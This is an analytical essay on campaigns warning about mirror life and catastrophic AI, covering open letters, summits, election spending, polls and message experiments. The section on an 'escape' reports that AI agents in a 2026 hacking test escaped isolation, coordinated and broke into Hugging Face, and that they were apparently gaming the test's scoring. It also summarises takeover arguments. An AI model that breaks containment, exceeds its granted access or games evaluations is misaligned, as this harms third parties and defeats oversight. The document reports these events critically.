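The authors had promised discussions in 2025, and several took place that year. In February, a group at the Asilomar anniversary conference signed a statement against creating mirror life. The Debrief reports that nearly a hundred scientists, ethicists and policymakers met in Paris in June. Scientists met again in Manchester in September, and the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine held a workshop later that month. The National University of Singapore co-hosted another meeting on 28 and 29 September 2026.

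The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund supports much of this activity. James Smith, an author of the *Science* article, runs it. Its donors include Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the Sloan, Packard, and Gordon and Betty Moore foundations, and the businessman Patrick Collison. The people who issued the warning therefore organise much of the discussion about whether it is right, with money from a donor that also funded the early research. This overlap does not show that the warning is wrong, but independent checks would be more convincing.

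Specialists and officials have dominated the meetings. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’* describes a workshop that the fund helped pay for, which included approaches to public engagement. But no citizens' panel took part in deciding to issue the warning or in drafting its recommendations.

Institutions responded much faster than they had to most of the public dialogues on nanotechnology:

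- **Scientific advisers:** UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. In March 2026 the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers called the risks from self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and those from mirror molecules low.
- **Academies:** the US National Academies published the proceedings of their workshop in 2026, which record the discussion but do not amount to a ruling on a ban.
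- **Funders:** the Sloan Foundation and several others said that they would not pay for work aimed at mirror organisms. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.
- **Companies:** some people in the biotechnology industry fear that restrictions will hold back useful products. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, warned in January 2026 that sufficiently powerful AI could greatly shorten the time needed to make a mirror bacterium.

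The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued in July 2026, went further. It bans federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous, and a footnote extends the ban to creating mirror organisms. The policy carries out a presidential order on risky research with germs in general, so the warning probably led to the footnote but not to the ban as a whole. The policy does not stop privately funded work, and officials say doing so would require further legislation.

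### Scientists who disagree

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, says that mirror organisms are far beyond present science, and he and others call a broad moratorium on early research premature. His laboratory makes mirror molecules, so he has more to lose from a wide ban than most, but also a better understanding of how hard the work is. Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas, doubts that mirror organisms will arrive soon or would be a threat. He told Ornes that they were "about position 382" on his list of dangers to humanity.

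The claim about immunity also faces a scientific objection, which is that sugar chains called glycans occur in both left- and right-handed forms, even in germs, and the immune system can recognise both. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, favours a ban on creating mirror life but agrees that the evidence on immunity needs checking. He told Ireland that researchers could do much of that checking without building anything dangerous. The results could weaken or strengthen the case considerably, but no safe experiment can show how a whole mirror bacterium would behave in the wild.

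Much of the practical argument is about ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins. A mirror ribosome could produce mirror drugs more cheaply, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror cell. Adamala would stop short of making one, while Zhu thinks the medical benefits justify developing one. Fady could accept mirror ribosomes if nobody ever put them into a cell. Researchers can therefore easily sign a general promise not to create mirror life while disagreeing about what work they may do next year.

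### Whether to publicise a hazard that nobody can produce

A warning about mirror life is an information hazard, because people who want to do harm can learn from it that a possible weapon exists. Nobody can withdraw it after publication. AI or ordinary progress will also weaken the obstacles that protect the world today. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who co-wrote the warning, has said that a sufficiently mischievous person could already start with what scientists have published, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. A false alarm could also frighten people, discourage useful research and make the next warning less credible.

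The *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria* (2024) addressed these objections. It gave two reasons for publicising this threat, without claiming that publicity is always the best response. First, well-meaning scientists were already working towards mirror cells and, without a warning, would probably have made them eventually. Second, the controls that might stop a malicious group, such as monitoring sales of key materials, need the cooperation of many researchers, companies and officials, who must know about the threat to guard against it.

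Timing was central to the case for publishing. The report estimated that building a mirror bacterium within a decade would take many skilled scientists and a large budget, an effort comparable to the Human Genome Project. It was therefore of very little use to a terrorist, though research funders could act on it immediately. The basic idea had also been in print since 1992, so anyone looking for it could have found it without the report.

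Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. Suppose that, without a warning, well-meaning researchers have a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster by 2050 and malicious groups have a 0.1 percent chance. If a warning cuts the researchers' risk to 1 percent and triples the malicious groups' risk, the total still falls from 5.1 to 1.3 percent. The result is different for a dangerous germ that a small laboratory could make today and that responsible scientists already avoid. If the risk is 0.1 percent from those scientists and 1 percent from malicious groups, a warning that halves the former and triples the latter raises the total from 1.1 to about 3 percent.

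It also helped that the group consulted privately before publishing. Members could change their minds in private, governments heard before the newspapers did, and other scientists received the detailed analysis together with the warning. Carl Sagan, by contrast, had gone to the public first with nuclear winter. But the private stage took almost three years, from Esvelt's dinner with Relman to publication, and for part of that time public money was still supporting research towards mirror cells.

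A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that publishing the concerns about mirror life also let anyone examine and dispute the reasoning behind one extreme case. Specialists in biological risk often say that they cannot describe their worst fears in public, which leaves outsiders unable to judge whether those fears are reasonable.

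## Open letters, summits and campaigns on advanced AI, 2023–2026

From 2023, people who feared advanced AI published open letters and a bestselling book, asked for places at government summits, briefed politicians and marched. They had to deal with companies that were already selling AI to millions of customers, whereas the biologists who feared mirror life could go to a few research funders before anyone had built it. By 2026 people in the AI industry were paying for election campaigns on both sides of the argument.

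### Two letters, a book and a proposed ban

OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. In an open letter dated 22 March, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Elon Musk, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and eventually more than 30,000 other people signed the letter, although some early signatures were fake.

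No major company paused, and Musk announced his own AI company that July. In April a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI law responded to the letter by calling for an international summit, though they found parts of it alarmist. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and three colleagues objected that the signatories were worrying about imaginary future minds while companies were already exploiting workers and concentrating power.

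On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, published a much shorter statement, a single sentence calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no remedy, so people who disagreed about remedies could all sign it. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies that a pause would have affected most. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her annual address that September. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, announced a summit on AI safety eight days after the statement was published. It may not have influenced him much, because he had already met the three company heads the week before it appeared.

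In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California argued that developers train AI systems rather than writing their goals directly, so a system can end up with goals nobody chose. They believed that a system much cleverer than people would pursue those goals even if it had to kill everyone to get resources or avoid interference. Because they thought there would be no second attempt, they wanted a treaty to halt the research. The philosopher William MacAskill objected that Yudkowsky and Soares assumed a sudden leap in ability, whereas gradual progress would let developers learn from weaker systems.

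The book became a New York Times bestseller, but no government has adopted the treaty. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, suspect that a message as blunt as the book's title catches people's attention but then makes most of them dismiss it.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. Signatories wanted governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task, until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Unlike the two appeals of 2023, the statement made public support a condition. It did not specify how to measure that support, but proposals for a global citizens' assembly might offer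 a way to do so.

Campaigners then recruited established organisations as well as individuals. The signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America.

By November 2026, a proposed ban had reached Congress. Representative Greg Casar said he and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The 2025 statement may have made such a bill easier to propose, but the two politicians had other reasons by then, including a series of accidents at AI companies.

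### Who got into the summits

Sunak's summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 people attended, from governments, companies, universities and a few civil society groups. The EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain also set up a public institute to test AI systems.

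Just before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, complained to Sunak in an open letter that he had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, while a few companies had a large part in the discussion. The organisers' choice of guests also narrowed the range of topics, as it had at the 1975 Asilomar meeting. The signatories were more concerned about employers using algorithms to sack people than about human extinction.

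In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish the level of risk at which they would stop developing or releasing a model if they could not make it safer. No government could enforce the promise. France invited more than 1,000 people to the Paris summit in February 2025, gave civil society a larger role, and widened the agenda to include jobs, energy and public services. About 60 countries signed the final statement, but Britain and the United States did not. The American vice president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety.

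The Indian government added a large public exhibition to its summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Far more members of the public could attend than at Bletchley, but they had no part in negotiating the declaration. Bletchley was the smallest and most exclusive of these summits, but it produced the most durable result, the British testing institute, probably because Sunak had already decided that he wanted one.

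### An escape and a call to slow down

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 had joined the attack.

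An open letter signed by 30,000 people in 2023 had not led to even a short pause in training. After the break-in, OpenAI said that it had stopped some of its training for two weeks and was delaying its largest planned training run. The break-in may not have been the only reason for these decisions, because OpenAI was also worried about the hacking ability of its next model.

In October, 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter that cited the break-in. According to a Russian trade-press report, *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026), they wanted companies to test dangerous models under independent supervision, disconnected from outside networks, and to record serious incidents in a register that would eventually become public. These requests were much narrower than the six-month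 pause, and engineers could act on the first immediately.

After the break-in, people still disagreed about whether AI could cause human extinction. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, who did not sign the October letter, called such incidents engineering failures rather than evidence of an existential threat. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commissioner responsible for technology, said the EU's AI law already gave enough protection.

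The break-in's effect on public opinion is also hard to measure. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) describes an American survey that used the same core questions in February–March and June–July. This design could have detected a change, but the second round ended on 19 July, only three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

Employees of AI companies also published an open letter in July, called "Pacing the Frontier". Two months later, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay with a similar title, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026). He gave the speed of recent progress as his first reason, and the similar titles do not show that the employees persuaded him.

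Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, agreeing on a pace across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed itself only to the first, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment. At the end of September, the White House and six companies agreed on further voluntary safety commitments.

On 30 November Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), with principles for legislation. Under these, governments could block models that failed independent tests, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. He said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, but he still thought a full pause was neither feasible nor desirable.

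On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that companies agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become and put safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The industry's language had moved much closer to that of the 2023 pause letter, but companies would have kept training more powerful systems under either plan.

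### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Many critics think that talk of extinction is good for business. A company that warns that its product might overpower humanity is also telling investors that the product is very powerful. The warning can draw attention away from harms that companies are causing now, and it may lead to expensive safety rules that a large company can afford and a small competitor can't. Amodei acknowledges in his first essay that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of trying to capture its regulators.

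In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting the winning company set the pace. When Amodei published his first essay, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting to investors of a market worth $30 trillion.

The best reply to the charge that extinction warnings are self-serving is that many of the people who give them do not profit from them. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and Bengio works at a university. Others in the industry have spent tens of millions of dollars fighting regulation, which makes little sense if the warnings are a scheme to obtain it. On the charge that the warnings distract from present harms, experiments have found that reading about extinction does not make people less concerned about those harms. None of this shows that a particular company is sincere, but a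 warning that is convenient for a company can still be true.

It is more useful to look at what a company gives up. Anthropic's six-week delay was a real sacrifice if it happened as Amodei described. But in February 2026 the company removed its promise to pause development on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. Amodei wants to slow down the use of each model to build the next, but Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that Anthropic presented this practice as a potential advantage over competitors in its filing for the share sale.

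The Center for AI Safety, whose 2023 statement Amodei had signed, turned these complaints into a public campaign on 18 November 2026, the day before the shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* said that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and that it used its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public. The signatories included Soares, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026).

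The statement also attracted people who want AI to develop faster, such as Guillaume Verdon, who runs an AI hardware company. Both they and people who want a ban could sign it because, like the one-sentence statement of 2023, it did not specify what should happen instead. Some signatories run other AI companies, so they had their own interests.

The organiser's role should also have been clearer. The Center for AI Safety's press release *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says that the centre "joined" a coalition in signing, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) say in the centre's newsletter, *AISN #86*, that it led the statement.

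Hiscott and Hendrycks count more than 1,000 signatories within a week. They also report that the share sale raised more than $81 billion, the most in history, so if the statement put off any investors, the effect was not visible. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz criticizes Amodei's argument that Anthropic needs to compete at the front of the field so that its good practices will spread to other companies. Mowshowitz says that this also encourages the others to race, and that Anthropic's best practices are still far from good enough.

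### Industry money in the 2026 elections

The AI industry was divided over regulation, and both sides funded political groups, including super PACs, which are American committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, and OpenAI's Brockman funded Leading the Future, a network that wanted light federal regulation and opposed stricter state laws. Anthropic and Amodei were among the backers of Public First, which supported candidates who favoured stricter rules.

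| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which notes that two of the races in the first column had not yet been called. Leading the Future won 85 percent of its races and Public First 59 percent, but the comparison is misleading because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats.

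White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that most of the money AI and cryptocurrency super PACs spent in competitive races went to losing candidates. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that the AI groups changed tactics because voters in both parties had turned against them. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) quotes Sledge's figure that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

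The best-known contest was in June, when Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, though these figures may be incomplete. The victory hurt Leading the Future in other ways, as NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI employees protested and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million.

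In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million backing Byron Donalds for governor, and he later publicly supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed.

Candidates who criticised the technology companies did well in November. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats who won in Texas and Ohio after campaigning on voters' unease about data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. But Democrats won almost everywhere that year, so it is hard to separate the effect of AI from that of an unpopular government. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Leading the Future's funders can get much of what they want by preventing a law, while Public First's funders have to get one passed.

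### Briefings, protests and planning disputes

Campaign groups with much less money used other methods. ControlAI, a British group, asked MPs and members of the House of Lords for private meetings, where it explained the risk of human extinction. PauseAI, which the Dutch programmer Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, organised street protests. Residents near proposed data centres in the United States mostly formed their own groups.

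| Method | People who had to agree | Scale | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's briefings | British ministers and parliament | A very small staff | More than 100 parliamentarians publicly backed binding rules; no law |
| PauseAI's protests | Governments and AI companies | About 300 people at its largest march, in London in February 2026 | Press coverage; no pause |
| Opposition to data centres | City councils, planning boards, local voters | More than 800 groups in 49 states | Blocked or delayed projects; 43 cities voted for restrictions in November 2026 |

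ControlAI's results are impressive for its size, but its supporters still make up only about 7 percent of the members of the two houses of Parliament, and the British government's AI update of September 2026 listed no bill on the most powerful systems. Even so, a politician who has publicly signed a statement will find it harder to dismiss the subject later.

ControlAI uses other arguments besides the risk of extinction. Its *Talking to friends and the public* advises volunteers to start with whatever the listener already cares about and to compare AI with bridges and aircraft, which have to pass safety checks. It also recommends quoting the heads of AI companies on the danger. Such quotes are persuasive, but they make the campaign depend partly on people whose motives many listeners doubt.

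PauseAI's most useful achievement may have been organising a letter that 60 British parliamentarians signed in August 2025. The letter accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promise by releasing a model before publishing enough safety information. Google said it had kept its commitments. A voluntary promise has no legal force, but campaigners can check a company's behaviour against it. PauseAI's marches have been too small to worry a government, but they cost little and reporters cover them.

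Opponents of data centres had the most direct effect, for much the same reasons that parents in the 1950s cared about fallout in milk. The problem was local and visible, and people could expect to notice it in their electricity bills. A city council could also solve it by refusing permission. By one count, opponents blocked or delayed more than $156 billion of construction in 2025, though a delayed project may still go ahead and a company that loses one site can look for another.

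Most of these residents were not trying to prevent a catastrophe. Restricting data centres could slow AI development if enough places did it, but it would not make anyone test a model for dangerous abilities. A council might also approve a data centre in exchange for cheaper electricity, after which many opponents would have no reason to keep objecting.

### What people think about AI and how much they care

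Polls in 2026 found majority support for regulating AI and considerable worry about it. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, reports a June survey of 1,007 likely American voters, 82 percent of whom agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show that they could control it. The survey's forced-choice questions are more informative, because people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them.

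Sixty-three percent of respondents chose a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21 percent did when the alternative was mandatory safety standards, which 66 percent chose. A campaigner for a ban and a company opposed to one could each quote one of these results as evidence of public support. Most respondents evidently wanted strict rules and would have accepted a ban only if they could not get them.

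Opinion of AI has gradually become more negative in some countries. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports a June survey of 2,055 British adults in which 52 percent saw more risks than benefits in AI, up from 48 percent in October 2023. If the earlier sample was about as large, that change is only slightly bigger than chance could produce.

Young Americans have changed their minds faster. Gallup found that 47 percent of those under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36 percent a year earlier. Across 32 countries, however, Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that opinion had changed little since a jump between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was new. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 9 Public Opinion* (2026), which compares many surveys, concludes that majorities in most countries still think AI's benefits outweigh its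 drawbacks.

The Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risks and signed the Pro-Human declaration, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, describe concern about losing control of AI as "holding steady" at around 60 percent in various polls, including Seismic's own. Their account conflicts with a claim circulated online that Seismic's survey found this concern had fallen from 67 to 36 percent in two years.

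The second account is much more credible. Seismic carried out its fieldwork only in June 2025, so its survey cannot show a two-year fall without comparison to an earlier poll, which may have used a different question. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction warnings have failed to mobilise people, so they had every reason to mention a collapse in concern if they had found one. But "around 60 percent in various polls" is a loose summary, and they acknowledge that some other polls suggest a decline in concern about AI's harms.

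Concern of this kind is of little use for predicting how people will vote, because that depends on salience, or how important people think an issue is compared with others. In the Seismic Foundation's survey, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as an important problem. *On the Razor's Edge*, the foundation's press release about the survey, is more hopeful for campaigners. It argues that concern about AI is close to becoming mainstream because people think AI will harm other things they care about, such as their children's chances of finding work. Both can be true, since a parent may worry about a daughter's first job without thinking of AI as a political issue.

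Trippenbach and colleagues also examined online searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the one-sentence statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported that a teenager, Adam Raine, had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot.

Search data measure interest only roughly. Someone who has just read a newspaper article about extinction has no need to search for the phrase, and search-trend figures usually show only a term's popularity relative to its own peak or to other terms. Still, the famous signatures apparently made few people want to find out more, and a single death had a greater effect.

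AI seems to have become a more important issue to the public in 2026. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes an international poll in which many respondents feared that AI would take control. In a November exit poll, 56 percent of American voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their decision, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Days earlier, HR NEWS had reported that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that would decide their votes.

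Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. A voter can call prices, immigration, health care and AI all major factors, but can rank only one first. The exit poll also covered AI and data centres in a single question, so its result combined people who were angry about their electricity bills with people who feared extinction.

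## Experiments on how to describe catastrophic AI risk, 2023–2026

Opinion polls can show how many people worry about AI, but not whether a particular warning made them worry. To find that out, researchers randomly assign people to read different messages, then ask everyone the same questions. The groups differ at the start only by chance, so a large difference in their answers must come from the messages. A control group that reads no warning shows how people would have answered without one.

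Researchers have tested messages about AI risk on tens of thousands of people. Several of the tests came from organisations choosing messages for their own campaigns, and some tests had no control group.

### Do extinction warnings distract people from present harms?

Critics of the 2023 open letters feared that talk of extinction would draw attention away from the harm AI was already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others saw headlines about present problems, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

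People who read about AI catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. They also remained much more concerned about biased decisions and job losses than about the end of humanity. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concludes that the public does not have to choose between discussing present harms and discussing catastrophe.

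This is good evidence about individual readers, since a substantial fall in concern about present harms would probably have shown up among so many participants. But a person can be very worried about two things at once, while a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose which to discuss. Unions and campaigners objected to the government's guest list and agenda for the Bletchley summit, and an experiment on newspaper readers cannot test that complaint. A few headlines also cannot reproduce the effect of years of news coverage.

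### Seismic's test of 18 messages

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which warnings would lead people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician. They wrote 18 short messages and tested them on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction.

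The study used maximum difference scaling, a form of best–worst testing. Each of the 1,063 participants answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, picked at random, and the participant chose the most and least compelling. The messages were shown 63,780 times in total, or about 3,500 times each. A message gets a high score if people choose it as most compelling much more often than as least compelling, and a score near zero if they choose it equally often for each.

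The method distinguishes between messages that would get similar scores in ordinary ratings. When people score messages one at a time from 1 to 10, many give nearly everything an 8.

The theme of jobs ranked first and children second. The three messages about children had the most consistent scores, so the exact wording seemed to matter least for that theme. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle. Participants tended to pick inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk ranked last. People aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth out of six, so Trippenbach and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they write in their summary that it was the weakest theme in every demographic group.

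The researchers conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. Their scores cannot establish this, because the scores only rank the messages against one another. Participants choose a best and a worst message in every question, so some message has to finish last however good it is. Suppose four messages would persuade 24, 23, 22 and 21 percent of readers to sign a petition. If participants judged them accurately, the fourth would consistently rank last, although it works nearly as well as the first. The ranking could look the same if none of the four would persuade anyone. Distinguishing these cases would require a control group and a count of signatures.

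Three messages are also a small sample of the ways to describe a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made a user doubt what was real, scored so low that it pulled down the theme's average, while the other two scored about zero.

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons for the weakness of extinction warnings:

- People defend themselves against reminders of their own death, often by dismissing the message.
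- People underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every four months grows 512-fold in three years, which is far more than most would guess.
- People respond more readily to information that they can connect with their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

All three are plausible, but the message test did not check any of them. Participants may have found the extinction messages unconvincing. The middling score for weapons of mass destruction, which also kill on a huge scale, suggests that mentioning mass death was not enough to put people off.

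Seismic, the campaign group that employs two of the four researchers, had identified jobs and relationships as promising subjects in its June 2025 survey, so the test supported a strategy the group was already developing.

### Social Change Lab's trial

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial of 11 arguments about AI with 3,467 British adults. The arguments covered harms including environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and extinction. According to the organisation's own account, *The data center fight is going global* (Waging Nonviolence, 2026), environmental harm was the strongest predictor of willingness to act, job losses ranked much lower, and extinction came last. A second-hand summary gives scores of 100 for the environment, 58 for jobs and 14 for extinction, and reports that more than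 a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

These scores seem to compare each argument with the winner. If so, they do not show how many extra people any argument persuaded, and a score of 14 could mean a small effect or almost none. Arguments ranked next to each other may also differ only by chance. If the trial divided its participants evenly among the 11 arguments and a control group, about 290 people read each argument. With groups that size and about a quarter of people signing, a difference of less than about seven percentage points between two arguments could easily be due to chance.

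Willingness to act was more closely correlated with anger than with fear or anxiety. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the ranking of arguments, because the researchers could randomly assign arguments to participants but could not assign feelings. People who already like to protest may also be quicker to get angry.

The article aims to recruit support for campaigns against data centres and promotes the Climate Emergency Fund, a donor that has put more than a third of its 2026 grants into groups working on data centres and AI. Social Change Lab names the same fund among its recent donors in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, an earlier request on Manifund for money to run message experiments, and mentions that its founder worked extensively with the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion. A result that favours environmental arguments is convenient for all of them,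 which is a good reason to want the full figures and an independent replication, even though the result may be right.

Jobs ranked first in the American test and well down the list in the British one. The countries may differ, but the tests also offered different choices. None of Seismic's six themes was about water, electricity or pollution, so the environment could not come first in its test. The only result the tests shared was that extinction came last, so organisers who had read only one test would print different leaflets depending on which it was.

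### Saying and doing

People are also poor at predicting what they will do. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, asked 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions about AI and automation. About 43 percent said yes, but when the researchers offered a link to the petition at the end of the survey, only about 3 percent of the whole sample signed it.

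If that ratio held generally, a message that raised the share of people promising to sign from 40 to 44 percent would bring in about three extra signatures for every thousand readers. The rate was much higher in Social Change Lab's trial, perhaps because its petition was easier to sign or because people are more willing to act just after spending time reading about a harm.

People can also be wrong about which message would move them. In LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, the researcher Ganga Shreedhar recalls that when asked what kind of climate message would motivate them, people preferred something gentle and polite. But when her team tried the messages on 350,000 people on social media, urgent ones that told readers what to do got a better response. Best–worst testing relies on the same kind of judgement, so the message that won Seismic's test might lose a trial in which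 people had to click, write or turn up.

### Fear and hope

Johanna divided 1,200 Americans into four groups for a master's dissertation at Oxford, and described the results on the Effective Altruism Forum. Three groups each read a different version of an article explaining that future AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control, and the fourth was a control group. The fearful version emphasized the danger, the hopeful one described promising efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope.

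The fearful article raised people's perception of the risk the most. Of those who read it, 9 percent called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2 percent of the control group. If the groups were equal in size, that was about 27 people compared with 6. Readers of the fearful article were also a third as likely as the control group to call the risk extremely low. The article also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most.

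All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful article raised it most, though the differences among the three were small enough to be due to chance. Readers of the hopeful article were more likely to believe that regulation would work and found the article more credible. The fearful and hopeful articles both made people slightly more willing to read and talk about the risks.

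The experiment tested each kind of appeal with a single article, so some other feature of the text may have caused the difference. Johanna, who had funding from Lightspeed Grants, warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, which makes it more likely that some results look important by chance. Still, the pattern fits the advice that Sandman and Valenti gave anti-nuclear campaigners in 1986, which was to offer frightened people something to do. Readers who believe in the danger have little reason to support action if they see none that would help.

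In another experiment, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read short stories about AI risks such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Every story raised concern, but stories about one named victim raised it more than stories that gave statistics. The most compelling story was about an imagined future victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. A vivid story can therefore make a catastrophe easier to picture before it has happened, but an invented victim does not show how likely that catastrophe is, a weakness shared by the film *Slaughterbots*.

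### How a real accident changed a focus group

The American firm Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The firm describes the results in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

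In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. The firm reports that talk of catastrophic risk then stopped sounding like scaremongering.

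The most successful script began with present concerns such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then covered the Hugging Face story, possible catastrophes and, finally, specific rules. Conservatives remained wary of "more regulation" in general but accepted particular measures. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce them competently.

Engagious gives neither the number of participants nor the name of its client, and it did not run the two rounds as an experiment. It also changed other parts of the script, such as dropping the claim that AI makes people stupid, which users of AI did not believe about themselves, and admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction. It is hard to say, then, how much of the difference in results came from the Hugging Face story. Engagious also wrote the script in favour of AI, whose arguments it calls weak, so participants may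 not have heard the best case for AI.

Even so, the result suggests that extinction warnings were less effective in 2025 partly because people found them implausible, since a real event made them easier to believe. If so, the tests by Seismic and Social Change Lab may already be out of date, because both took place before the attack. However, METR, which investigated the attack, thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test's scoring system worked, so a persuasive script would still be wrong if it left people believing the agents had turned against humanity.

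### An evening at Harvard

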